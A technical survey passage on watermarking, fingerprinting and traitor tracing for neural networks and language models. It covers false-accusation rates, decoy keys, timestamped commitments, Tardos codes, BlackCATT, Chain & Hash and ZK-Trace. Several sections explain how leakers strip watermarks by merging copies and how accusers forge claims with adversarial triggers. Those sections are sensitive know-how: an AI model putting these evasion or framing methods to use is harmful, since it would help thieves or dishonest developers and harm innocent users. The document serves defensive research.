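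In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much these baselines vary between ownership tests. For each test, they recorded the highest score among independently trained models and the lowest score among fine-tuned copies of their own model.

| Evidence of ownership | Independent models, CIFAR-10 | Copies, CIFAR-10 | Independent models, CelebA | Copies, CelebA |
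|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images with random wrong labels | 10% | 48% | 26% | 59% |
| Triggers that share features with ordinary data | 2% | 64% | 4% | 2% |
| Triggers disguised as ordinary images | 23% | 100% | 55% | 56% |
| Wrong answers planted in replies to queries | 1% | 76% | 7% | 45% |
| Images altered to mislead the owner's model | 28% | 87% | 21% | 36% |

A threshold of 50% would miss a copy in the first row on CIFAR-10 and flag an independent model in the third row on CelebA. A threshold of 90% would miss copies in all but one case. For triggers that share features with ordinary data, an independent CelebA model scored higher than a copy, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

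### Testing reference models

The most direct remedy is to measure the scores of unwatermarked models. The developer collects $m$ reference models that never carried its watermarks and runs the complete tracing test on each one for every user. It keeps only the highest score from each model, which accounts for the number of users. It then sets the threshold at the highest of these $m$ scores and accuses a user only if the suspect model's score for that user is above it.

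This gives a known error rate if an innocent suspect model comes from the same population as the reference models. Any of the $m+1$ models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so

$$\Pr(\text{false accusation}) \le \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

An overall false accusation rate of 1% therefore requires 99 reference models. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model on a single graphics processor, so training 99 would take about 30 hours. A rate of one in a million would require 999,999 models and 34 years on the same processor. Large language models cost far too much to train for this purpose, so a developer would have to use whatever independent models it could download.

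The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 models that the developer might have collected. An unlucky set could contain only low-scoring models, which would make the threshold too low. About one in 20 developers who followed this procedure would have a real error rate above 3%.

The assumption about the population is a bigger problem than the cost, because a developer can't know how the maker of an unseen model trained it. Suppose 90 of the 99 reference models are trained from scratch and nine are fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. If the suspect model is also based on Llama-2-7B, only those nine are comparable with it, and the lowest false positive rate the developer can guarantee is 1 in 10. The developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of model it expects to test, or use the highest of those thresholds for all of them. It should also exclude any reference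 model that it used to choose the triggers, such as the one used in DeepTracer's filter.

Liu and colleagues describe three thresholds that a judge could use in an ownership dispute. The first is the highest score among independent models, as above. The second is the lowest score among known copies, which makes false claims harder but lets a thief escape by damaging the watermark a little more. The third, which they consider the most sensible, is the average score of independent models and copies. This compromise doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. A more durable watermark would raise the copies' scores, and therefore the threshold, without changing the risk to innocent people at any given score.

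### Randomising the keys

A developer can avoid guessing about the population of models without watermarks by choosing the keys at random. For a trigger set, it draws a separate random label for each user and each image before it trains the copies. A model without a watermark then matches the label on each image with probability $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. As with FedTracker's random tables, the binomial formula is exact even if the suspect model's answers are biased or correlated.

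With ten classes, the model that classifies every noise image as "frog" should match only about ten of each user's 100 random labels. At a threshold of 30 matches, the exact false match rate is $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per user, or 1 in 41,000 across 1,000 users. If the developer excludes each image's true class when drawing the labels, as *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* does, the probability of a match on one image can rise to $1/(K-1)$, and the developer should use that value in the formula.

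For language models, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a cryptographic hash function instead of a random draw. Such a function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The developer writes a list $Q$ of ten unusual questions and a list $R$ of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The target response for question $q_i$ is number $j$ on the list, where

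$$j = \text{Hash}(q_i,\ Q,\ R) \bmod 256.$$

The developer then fine-tunes the model to give these responses and claims ownership of any model that gives at least two of the ten. Russinovich and colleagues measured a match rate below 1 in 1,000 per question for models without the fingerprint. Putting 1 in 1,000 into the binomial formula gives a false positive rate of $4.48 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 22,000.

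That calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent and that other models have a similarly low match rate. The hash allows a bound without either assumption. If no response on the list is the beginning of another, each answer can match at most one of the 256, so the probability of a match is at most 1/256 per question. Even a model that answers "Sure" to everything would reach two matches only about one time in 1,500. Requiring three matches lowers this to about 1 in 140,000. A copy that still gives 90% of its target responses would almost always meet the stricter rule, so the rule misses few copies unless a thief has badly damaged the fingerprint.

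Random keys also have drawbacks. With random labels, a copy has to memorise each image separately, whereas it can learn one rule for the whole set if all the triggers have the same label. The developer also can't change the keys of copies it has already delivered. Some designs don't allow random labels at all. EmbTracker, for example, trains a copy to react to one word with one output, so the developer can't assign a different output to each test sentence.

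Finally, the keys have to stay secret. In *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026), the developer calculates the false accusation rate from the randomness of innocent users' keys, whatever bits it reads from the suspect model. The calculation is valid only if the model, and the way the developer came to test it, reveal nothing about those keys beyond how common each bit value is. If a thief learned user 7's key, they could train a model to match it, and the calculated rate would no longer apply to user 7.

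### Adding decoy keys

If the developer can't make the formula exact, it can still control the error rate by choosing at random which keys to issue. It draws more keys than it needs, all by the same process, assigns some at random to users, and keeps the rest as decoys that never go into any model. When a suspect model turns up, the developer scores all the keys and accuses a user only if that user's key scores better than every decoy. This is an application of permutation testing, a standard statistical method that compares a result with the results of randomly rearranging the labels.

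Suppose there are $N$ issued keys and $D$ decoys. If the suspect model has no connection with the developer's choice of keys, swapping an issued key with a decoy would not change the probability of any set of scores. Without ties, each key therefore has the same probability, $1/(N+D)$, of ranking first. Only one key can do so, which means the probabilities for the $N$ issued keys add up:

$$\Pr(\text{an issued key ranks first}) = \frac{N}{N+D}.$$

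To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$, the developer needs

$$D \ge \frac{N(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

To keep the overall false accusation rate at 1%, a developer needs 99,000 decoys for 1,000 users, or 990 for ten users. If an issued key ties with the best decoy, the developer accuses nobody, which can only lower the rate.

The rule also works when several users merged their copies. The developer can accuse everyone whose key beats all the decoys, and the probability of at least one false accusation is still $N/(N+D)$, because an issued key can beat every decoy only when an issued key ranks first.

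The derivation does not require independent answers, and the "frog" model again shows why. If the developer spreads the ten classes evenly over 1,000 keys and issues ten of them at random, 100 keys have the target label "frog". They all score 100 on this model, so any issued key among them almost certainly ties with a decoy, and the developer accuses nobody. The developer might also miss a leak by a user whose key has the target label "frog" if the copy had learned to call all noise "frog". But the perfect score would not be evidence against that user in particular, because every "frog" key would get the same score.

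The work needed to test decoys depends on the watermark. In the scheme by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, all users share the same images, so a decoy is another list of labels, and the developer can compare the model's answers with 99,000 more lists without making any more queries. In FedTracker, a decoy is another table and fingerprint, which the developer can test in a fraction of a second once it has the weights. But in the photo app example, each key has its own 100 images, so testing 99,000 decoys would take 9.9 million queries.

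In EmbTracker, any word in the model's vocabulary that isn't a user's trigger word can serve as a decoy. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries, so with ten users an unwatermarked model would lead to an accusation at most once in 3,200 times. The decoys would help in the earlier example of a user whose trigger word is "superb", since other words of praise would probably score as high on an ordinary film-review classifier. But with 1,000 users, the rate can't go below 3.1%, because there are no more words to use as decoys. Testing every word on 100 sentences would also take 3.2 million queries.

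Decoys adjust the threshold to the suspect model. With 128-bit fingerprints and random tables, the best of 99,000 decoys would typically match about 89 bits by chance. A FedTracker copy with 111 matching bits would pass easily, although it failed the 90% test. But decoys can't provide evidence as strong as an exact formula can. However well a user's key matches, the developer learns only that it beat $D$ decoys. An overall error rate of one in a million for 1,000 users would require almost a billion decoys.

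The guarantee also depends on treating issued keys and decoys alike. FedTracker picks its users' fingerprints to be as different as possible, so the developer would have to pick the decoys in the same search. A bigger problem is that FedTracker's averaged model may keep traces of the users' fingerprints. If it does, it will tend to match issued keys better than decoys that the developer never put into any copy. The developer could then falsely accuse a user with a probability much higher than $N/(N+D)$ if a hacker stole that model from the server.

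### When the accuser chooses the evidence

All three methods assume that the developer fixed the keys without knowing the suspect model. If the developer can choose the keys after seeing the model, a perfect match proves nothing. The company in the photo app example could send 100 pictures to a stranger's app, write down the answers and present them as the labels it had assigned to user 7, which would give a score of 100 out of 100. With access to the weights, it could draw a new random table, use it to read off 128 bits and record them as user 7's fingerprint. An honest developer could cause a milder form of the same problem by trying several scoring rules and reporting the one that gives the clearest result.

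A timestamped commitment prevents the developer from changing the labels on the keys later without being detected. Before delivering any copies, the developer puts all the keys, the users' names, the decoys and the decision rule into one file, together with a long random number. It then publishes a hash of the file on a dated public record. The hash reveals nothing useful about the keys. In a dispute, the developer shows the file to a judge, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. If even one label had been changed, the hashes would differ.

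The accuser must have committed to the keys before the suspect model existed, which can be difficult to establish. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the judge compares the accuser's timestamp with the suspect's only if the suspect has one. An innocent developer who never registered a model might be unable to show that it existed before the accuser's keys. The judge also needs to know how many commitments the accuser has made. An accuser who had published commitments to 1,000 sets of keys could reveal only the set that happened to match, which would make a false accusation up to 1,000 times as likely.

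Deriving the target responses from a hash does not prove when the questions were chosen. Russinovich and colleagues argue that nobody can forge their fingerprint without fine-tuning the model, because the probability of guessing all ten responses is at most $(1/256)^{10}$. But a claim requires only two matches. Suppose a forger finds 20 questions that a stranger's model answers with responses from the list. The forger can choose ten of the 20 in 184,756 ways, and each choice produces new targets because the hash depends on the whole list of questions. At a success rate of 1 in 1,500, more than 100 of these lists would pass. Requiring a commitment to the questions from before the stranger's model existed would rule this out. Russinovich and colleagues instead settle disputes by who can show a valid fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model, which dates the models but not the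 questions.

### False claims that a timestamp does not prevent

Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can succeed even with a valid timestamp. They used adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Such inputs often mislead other models for the same task in the same way. An accuser can therefore register a set of them as triggers and wait for someone else to train a model that makes the same mistakes. The accuser needs data similar to the other developer's but doesn't need access to the model, which may not even exist yet.

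The researchers tested this on six schemes, five of which count matching answers. Their prepared triggers matched independent CIFAR-10 models on 69–100% of inputs, depending on the scheme and how similar the two parties' data and network designs were. For models trained on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, they matched on 73–97%. They also matched Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, on about 68% of inputs, although the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. Every false claim exceeded the threshold that Liu and colleagues consider most sensible.

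Setting the threshold at the lowest score among known copies stopped only a few of the claims. The paper names only one scheme that resisted, which uses triggers disguised as ordinary images and did so on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its tables show that the scheme that plants wrong answers in replies to queries also resisted on CIFAR-10 when the two parties used different data and designs, scoring 69.3%, below its threshold of 76%.

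The second of these schemes derives each wrong label from the input with a secret key, which should have made it hard to attack. But the label deliberately stays the same when the input changes slightly, so that a thief can't detect the planted answers by asking nearly the same question twice. The accuser could find out the label first and then adjust the image so that independent models give that label. This attack doesn't work on Chain & Hash, where any change to a question draws new targets for the whole list. A similar rule for images would require the developer to commit to the exact images before a judge draws the labels at random. Independent models would then match a label only by chance, however carefully the developer had prepared the images.

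These experiments concern ownership claims, but a developer could use the same method to frame a user. If it prepared user 7's triggers to match nearly any model for the task, almost every stranger's model would be attributed to user 7. Honestly prepared decoys would make the case against user 7 look stronger, because they would all score much lower.

Reference models can expose triggers that produce false accusations if the judge trains the models. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge run the accuser's triggers on several independent models and reject the claim if it would succeed against all of them. For tracing, the judge could apply this check to each user's triggers. An accuser could submit many claims to learn about the judge's models, then design triggers that fail on them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

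Innocent developers can also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the match score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced score would still exceed the 29% threshold recommended for the scheme that uses unrelated images with random labels. The judge's check is more promising because it doesn't require innocent developers to accept lower accuracy in exchange for protection.

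*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in tests that compare two models without any watermark. Many of these tests measure the distance between the models' outputs on chosen images and treat a small distance as evidence of copying. A dishonest accuser can make independent models look like copies by registering images that are unusually easy to classify, because nearly all good models give the same confident answers on them. In one test with photographs of dogs, this reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. The average for real copies was 0.108, so the independent models were, on average, closer to the accuser's model than the copies were.

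FIT-Print replaces the comparison between models with a comparison to a fixed target, a string $F$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. The developer adjusts the test images until its own model's outputs, after a set calculation $f$, come close to this string. It then accuses the maker of a suspect model $M$ of copying if the average distance to the target over the test images is small enough:

$$\text{average of } \text{dist}\big(f[M(x)],\ F\big) \le \tau.$$

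Agreement between two models is no longer enough, because their outputs must also match a particular string, $F$. Easy images produce similar outputs in most models, but those outputs are usually unrelated to $F$. The paper reports that FIT-Print stopped all the false claims tested, raised no false alarms on independent models and recognised every reused model. To get the same protection against new attacks, the accuser should not be free to choose $F$, because they could look at the strings that ordinary models tend to produce and pick one of those. Deriving $F$ from a hash, as Chain & Hash does with its responses, would make this harder.

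### Can a developer still frame a user?

FIT-Print and Chain & Hash protect independent developers from false ownership claims. Neither identifies users, so neither can protect a user from a false accusation by the model's developer. A developer could extend Chain & Hash by giving each user a separate list of questions and committing to all the lists in advance. The developer then couldn't invent a list for user 7 after finding a suspect model. But the developer could still fine-tune a copy on user 7's real questions and responses, leak it, and accuse user 7 with a valid commitment and a perfect match.

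EmbTracker makes this especially easy, even though each user's trigger word comes from a signature that only the user can produce. The developer has to know the word to insert the watermark, which it does by replacing one entry in the model's table of word meanings. It could make a second copy with user 7's watermark in the same way. Zhao and colleagues suggest including a date in the signed message and registering the trigger words with an outside authority. That would help decide which of two watermarks in a model came first, but a copy the developer planted would contain the right word with the right date.

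ZK-Trace goes further by giving each user a secret that the developer never sees. Karim and colleagues designed it for a network of stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation. Each station publishes equations that contain deliberate errors and are practically impossible to solve without its secret. A hash of these equations serves as the station's 128-bit identity mark, which is trained into the shared model. The station can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the secret without revealing it. In tests, the verification program accepted the legitimate station and rejected every forged proof.

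To make leaks traceable in ZK-Trace, the developer adds a secret row of bits to each station's copy of the model and keeps a record of every row. The stations' identity marks can't show who leaked the model, because the shared model contains all of them. The developer chooses and adds each row without using the station's own secret, so tracing a leak to a station doesn't require the station to hold a matching secret.

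The proof therefore protects a station from impostors who copy its public identity mark. It doesn't help a station accused of a leak, because innocent and guilty stations can both prove that they know their secrets. ZK-Trace also includes a commitment to each row, and a judge holds the opening, so the developer can't substitute another row later. But Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could put the original row into another copy, and they assume that the developer is honest. They add that proving a station received its copy would require a signed delivery receipt.

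Even a receipt would show only that the station had the copy, which the developer also had. Cryptography could rule out framing by the developer only if the finished copy contained a mark that a judge could recognise but that the developer never saw and couldn't reproduce.

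## How do tracing codes limit false accusations?

Researchers call it collusion when several users merge their copies into one model before leaking it. One person can do this by joining under two names. In a test with 20 users, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two copies damaged the users' watermarks more than any other change they tried. The merged model stayed accurate, and the attack needed no training data.

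Collusion helps leakers hide and can also make an innocent user look guilty. Suppose users 1 and 2 merge copies with the following 8-bit fingerprints. The merged copy keeps every bit the two fingerprints share, and could end up with either value wherever they differ.

| | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| User 1 (leaker) | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| User 2 (leaker) | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Merged copy | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
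| User 9 (innocent) | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

The merged copy matches each leaker on six bits and user 9 on all eight. Such a match is unlikely with long random fingerprints, but some designs fail in similar ways. Karim and colleagues tested a scheme modelled on DeepMarks, an older design with a code meant to resist collusion. The code assumes the developer can read every bit correctly. Federated training introduced bit errors, and the scheme accused an innocent user in 50% of the mergers tested.

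A tracing code assigns marks in a way that limits the probability of accusing an innocent user, even when leakers merge their copies. The developer chooses the limit before issuing any copies.

### Tardos codes

Gábor Tardos introduced the best-known tracing codes in 2003, for copies of digital content. For each position in the fingerprint, the developer draws a secret probability $p$, then gives each user a 1 in that position with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise. For example, half the users might have a 1 in the first position, but only one in 20 in the second.

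Fair coin flips would be simpler, but they let leakers escape. Suppose three leakers merge copies with fair random bits, and wherever their bits differ, the merged copy has the bit that only one of them had. A user gains a point for each match and loses a point for each mismatch. All three leakers have the same bit a quarter of the time, which gives them three points in total. Otherwise one matches and two don't, for a total of $-1$. Their average total is therefore

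$$\tfrac14 \times 3 + \tfrac34 \times (-1) = 0,$$

the same as for three innocent users. In a position where only 5% of users have a 1, the same strategy gives the leakers an average total of about 1.06 points under the scoring rule described below. All three usually have a 0 there, so the merged copy has to match them all. Because the probabilities are secret, the leakers can't adapt their strategy to each position.

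The required length grows with the square of the number of leakers but only with the logarithm of the number of users. Karim and colleagues give a planning formula for a code that should catch groups of up to $c$ leakers among $N$ users:

$$n \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\,\ln\frac{N}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of accusing anyone innocent. (They multiply this by a further factor if the developer misreads some bits.) With ten users and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, catching pairs takes about 182 bits and catching groups of four takes about 728. With ten million users, catching pairs takes 455.

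Later versions of the code allow more than two symbols, so a developer can use all of a classifier's labels. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) analyses both two-symbol codes and those with more symbols, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues take their threshold from it.

Proofs that the code catches leakers rely on the marking assumption, which says that each symbol in the merged copy matches the symbol at least one leaker had in that position. Neural networks often violate it. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, a copy made by merging two users' models and pruning the result gave 31.7% of triggers a label that neither user's model gave. Such violations can cause missed leaks, but the limit on false accusations doesn't depend on the assumption.

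### How BlackCATT scores a suspect model

BlackCATT, the scheme by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, applies a Tardos code to the labels on a trigger set:

1. The server creates 250 trigger images, which start as random noise. Every user's copy has the same triggers.
2. For each trigger, the server draws a secret list of probabilities, one for each label. No probability can be below a cutoff $\tau$, which is 0.01 for ten classes.
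3. For each user and trigger, the server draws a label from that trigger's list and trains the user's copy to give it.
4. The server also averages pairs of copies during training and adjusts them so that each average gives one of the two users' labels.
5. To test a suspect model, the developer sends the triggers one at a time and updates every user's total after each answer.

The fourth step makes the scheme resist collusion. By the end of training, the developer identified at least one leaker in all 100 mergers of two copies on both networks tested. With five leakers, the developer still identified at least one in every merger on ResNet-18, but identified none in 54% of mergers on VGG-16.

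According to *Towards Traitor Tracing*, finding one leaker among 100 users took an average of 18 queries when users shared triggers, and would take about 600 if each user had separate ones.

Suppose the suspect model gives an answer whose secret probability for that trigger is $p$. Each user's score for the query is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{(1-p)/p} & \text{if the user's label is the same as the answer,}\\[2pt] -\sqrt{p/(1-p)} & \text{if it is different.}\end{cases}$$

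Matching a rare label is stronger evidence than matching a common one. If 1% of users should have the label, a match adds 9.95 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.10. At 50%, a match adds one point and a mismatch subtracts one.

### Why the model's answers don't matter

An innocent user's label matches the answer with probability $p$, provided that the server drew it independently of the suspect model's answers. The user's average score for the query is then

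$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}-\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.$$

Because the mean is zero, the variance is the average of the squared score:

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-p)+p = 1.$$

Both results hold for every value of $p$, so they hold whichever label the model gives. A model without a watermark could answer "frog" to all 250 triggers, and each user's total would still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 250. A separate draw for each trigger also makes the scores independent, even if the answers aren't. The randomness comes from the labels, as in any scheme with random keys.

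The same calculation applies to an innocent user when others have leaked a merged copy. The developer can therefore use one threshold for both wrong-model and wrong-user errors, without knowing which kind of suspect model it has.

### Calculating the threshold

Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. If there are $t$ quantities, each with mean 0, variance 1 and a value of at most $B$, then

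$$\Pr(\text{total} \ge Z) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{Z^2}{2t+\tfrac23 BZ}\right).$$

In BlackCATT, the largest possible score for a query is just below $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so $B = 1/\sqrt{\tau}$ is safe. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$, writing $L = \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and solving for $Z$ gives the threshold:

$$Z = \frac{BL}{3}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{BL}{3}\right)^2+2tL}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\tau = 0.01$ and 250 queries, $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 13.8. The threshold is then $46.1+\sqrt{2{,}121+6{,}908} \approx 141$.

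A leaked copy can easily reach this. If all ten labels are equally likely, each match is worth three points, and a copy that gives all the right labels scores 750.

The threshold of 141 is cautious. An innocent user's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250} \approx 15.8$, so 141 is almost nine standard deviations above the mean. If the total followed a bell curve, a threshold of 75 would be enough for a one-in-a-million error rate. The threshold from Bernstein's inequality is higher because it also allows for a few matches on rare labels, which are worth almost ten points each and whose effect a bell curve could underestimate. *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* (Simone and Skoric, 2010) found that the real false accusation probability is even lower than the bell curve predicts for some realistic settings. But the real probability also depends on which symbols the leakers choose.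 *False Positive probabilities in q-ary Tardos codes* (Simone and Skoric, 2012) compared several strategies for choosing them and found that the strongest one varied with the number of symbols, the code length and the number of leakers. A developer who can't predict the suspect model's answers is therefore safer with the higher threshold.

### Many users and repeated tests

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to one in a million, but this limits the probability of a false accusation for each innocent user, and their formula doesn't include the number of users. With 60 users, the probability of accusing at least one innocent user is at most 60 in a million. To limit this overall probability to $\varepsilon$, the developer can replace $L$ with $\ln(N/\varepsilon)$, where $N$ is the number of users.

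BlackCATT recalculates the threshold after every query and accuses a user as soon as their total exceeds it. Stopping early keeps some triggers secret for future cases. But the formula limits the false-accusation rate only for a single test, after a number of queries chosen in advance. With repeated testing, an innocent user whose total would be below the threshold after 250 queries might be accused because it was briefly above the threshold after 80.

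With these settings, no total can exceed the threshold before the tenth query, which leaves 241 chances for an error. Adding up the limits gives an error probability of at most 241 in a million per user, or about 0.5% for 20 users. The true increase is probably much smaller, because each total differs from the previous one by only one query, but the stated limit of one in a million no longer applies.

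A developer can solve this by using the last query's threshold from the first query onward. Doob's maximal inequality, a standard result about running totals, shows that Bernstein's limit also applies to the probability that an innocent user's total reaches this fixed threshold at any time during the 250 queries. Alternatively, the developer can keep the moving threshold and divide $\varepsilon$ by the number of tests. The table compares these options for a leaked copy that gains three points per query.

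| Rule | Limit of one in a million applies to | Threshold at query 250 | Queries before accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold, uncorrected | One user, one test | 141 | 34 |
| Fixed threshold | One user, all 250 tests | 141 | 48 |
| Fixed threshold, corrected for 20 users | All users, all 250 tests | 163 | 55 |
| Moving threshold, corrected for 20 users and 250 tests | All users, all 250 tests | 204 | 55 |

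The fixed threshold corrected for 20 users is the best choice here. It finds this copy as quickly as the fully corrected moving threshold, and it is more likely to detect a damaged copy that gains points slowly. It uses 21 more queries than the original rule.

*Towards Traitor Tracing* uses a sequential test that can either accuse a user or clear the model. For each user, the developer calculates how many times likelier the scores so far are if that user is the leaker than if they are innocent. The developer accuses a user once this ratio exceeds about one million, and clears the model if the ratio falls below about 1/1,000 for every user. An innocent user's ratio has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever exceeding one million, however many queries the developer makes.

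This limit also applies to each user separately, and it holds only if the probabilities for innocent users are correct. The researchers estimated these probabilities from merged watermarked copies. With an unwatermarked model, an innocent user's scores would have the same mean and variance but could follow a different distribution, for example if the model gave rare labels more often. The scheme also accuses anyone whose total exceeds the Bernstein threshold, so the errors from that rule have to be added. The printed formula for this second rule lacks a minus sign, which *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* restores.

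### When the triggers depend on the labels

BlackCATT's limit on false accusations requires an innocent user's labels to be independent of the suspect model's answers, but the scheme weakens this independence. After each training round, the server changes the trigger images slightly to help the copies learn their labels. The copies therefore learn the watermark earlier in training, but the images may acquire features that suggest particular labels to other networks too.

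Suppose a label has a secret probability of 10%, but five of the 20 users happen to receive it. Adjusting the image to suit the copies may make it look slightly more like that class. If an unrelated model gives that label, 25% of the users match instead of the expected 10%. A match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts 1/3, so the users' average score is 0.5 instead of 0. If this happened on every trigger, the average user would score 125 over 250 queries, and some innocent users would probably pass the threshold of 141.

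That case is extreme because most images would not mislead an unrelated model so reliably. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail, although the rate they measured for unrelated models was close to the theoretical limit. They point out that a user would be falsely accused only if the user's labels fit the images' features on many triggers.

Decoy keys would not solve this problem because the server adjusted the images to suit the users' labels. A decoy list drawn afterwards would match an unrelated model less often than the real lists do. Leaving the images unchanged would make an unrelated model's outputs independent of the labels again, but a model would then take much longer to learn the watermark.

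In federated learning, labels can also spread between copies. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics* warns that the updates users send back contain traces of their watermarks, which the server passes on to everyone. If user 3 leaks a copy with traces of user 5's labels, user 5's average score may be above zero. An independently trained model has no such traces, so this problem mainly causes wrong-user errors.

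### False accusations with nearly equal label probabilities

A setting called $\kappa$ controls how much the secret probabilities vary. With ten classes, the average probability is always 10%. At BlackCATT's default of $\kappa = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points (ignoring the cutoff), so a few labels are common and many are rare. At $\kappa = 100$, the standard deviation is about one point, so all ten labels are nearly equally likely.

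*Towards Traitor Tracing* found that $\kappa = 100$ identified leakers with fewer queries, because a merged network tends to give the label that most of the copies merged into it give. But Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also saw "non-negligible false accusations against specific users in certain cases" with this value. The problem was worst on VGG-16, when leakers merged their copies, pruned the result heavily and retrained it. The retrained model recovered its tendencies from the original task but had lost most of the watermark.

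The threshold formula doesn't contain $\kappa$, and an innocent user's score has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the label probabilities are. If the researchers used their usual limit of one in a million, false accusations should have been too rare to see in a few hundred trials. So the labels and answers probably weren't independent.

This finding matters for unwatermarked models, even though the models it describes came from leaked copies. A network that has lost most of its watermark responds to the trigger images much as an unrelated network would, based on the features it detects in them.

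A lower $\kappa$ probably helps because one label often dominates a trigger. Suppose a label has a probability of 30% and eight of 20 users receive it. If an unrelated model gives that label because of the image, their average score across all 20 users is about 0.22, compared with 0.5 in the example with equal probabilities, so innocent users are still affected, but less.

### Shared fingerprints for language models

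Leakers with several copies of a language model can run every prompt through all of them and compare the answers instead of averaging the weights. If each copy has entirely separate fingerprints, any prompt that triggers one of them produces a disagreement, and the leakers can then give the majority answer, give the minority answer or refuse to reply.

Nasery and colleagues counter this by choosing each copy's pairs at random, so any group of copies is likely to share some. They assume leakers must give an answer when all their copies agree on it, so the shared pairs still provide evidence. In experiments with 2,048 copies and groups of three leakers, the method nearly always found a leaker when it used more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. The number of pairs needed to guarantee finding a leaker grows very quickly with the size of the group, but running more copies also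 costs the leakers more.

A Tardos-style calculation shows why the highest-score rule needs a threshold. If each copy has a 24.3% chance of containing each of 2,048 pairs, three leakers' copies share about $2{,}048 \times 0.243^3 \approx 29$ pairs. If the leakers refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, they still reveal these 29 responses, and each leaker gets 29 points.

Now suppose someone steals the developer's original model, which has no fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are plausible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% under the original model. If the thief's service samples its answers at random, it would also give about 29 of the 2,048 responses. These come from unrelated pairs, so an average copy gets only seven points, and the highest-scoring of the 2,048 copies typically gets 15 or 16. Under the highest-score rule, the developer would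 attribute the stolen model to that copy's user.

Because the developer assigned the pairs independently of the suspect model, an innocent copy's score out of 29 follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 0.243. Requiring at least 24 points would keep the false accusation rate across all 2,048 copies below one in a million, and all three leakers would easily reach that threshold. The developer would recalculate the threshold for each suspect model from the number of responses that model gave.

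Nasery and colleagues do provide a limit on false positives for ownership claims. They draw each response at random from $k$ candidate words, so an unrelated model gives the chosen one with probability at most $1/k$. If the developer claims ownership when more than $m$ of $M$ responses match, with $m$ above $M/k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{false claim}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

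With 1,024 pairs, three candidates per pair and a threshold of 512, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$. This protects unrelated developers, but the stolen original is the developer's own model, so the limit doesn't apply to which user the tracing rule would name.

### ZK-Trace checks each accusation separately

In ZK-Trace, the scheme by Karim and colleagues, each station's secret row is 512 bits from a Tardos code. The developer reads 512 bits from the suspect model's weights and scores every row with the rule BlackCATT uses, but with two symbols instead of ten.

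Some of the secret probabilities can be as low as 1 in 600, which would make a single match worth up to 24 points. For ten stations, Bernstein's inequality would require a total of about 210. Karim and colleagues start with a lower threshold of about 101, then calculate a false accusation limit for the particular bits they have read. Let $r_b$ be the probability that an innocent station has the same bit as the suspect model in position $b$. For any positive number $\alpha$, the average of $e^{\alpha \times \text{score}}$ in that position is

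$$M_b = r_b\,e^{\alpha\sqrt{(1-r_b)/r_b}}+(1-r_b)\,e^{-\alpha\sqrt{r_b/(1-r_b)}}.$$

Multiplying these averages over all positions gives a limit for all $N$ stations together:

$$\Pr(\text{any innocent station scores above } z) \le N\,e^{-\alpha z}\prod_b M_b.$$

A program looks for a value of $\alpha$ that makes the limit small and controls for rounding errors. If the limit is below the permitted rate, the developer can accuse the station. If the score is above 101 but the limit is too high, the result is only a lead. This procedure is better than relying on the lower threshold alone, because the test automatically becomes stricter when a suspect model has many rare bits.

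The tests covered 160 copies from single stations and 720 averages of two copies, and all 880 models met the limit. The rule named a leaker for all of the single-station copies and 712 of the averages.

The rule also flags very negative scores, because a leaker who can work out a copy's bits could train the copy to give the opposite bits, turning a high positive score into a strongly negative one. An innocent station could then be accused by chance at either extreme, so Karim and colleagues divide the permitted error rate equally between the two extremes.

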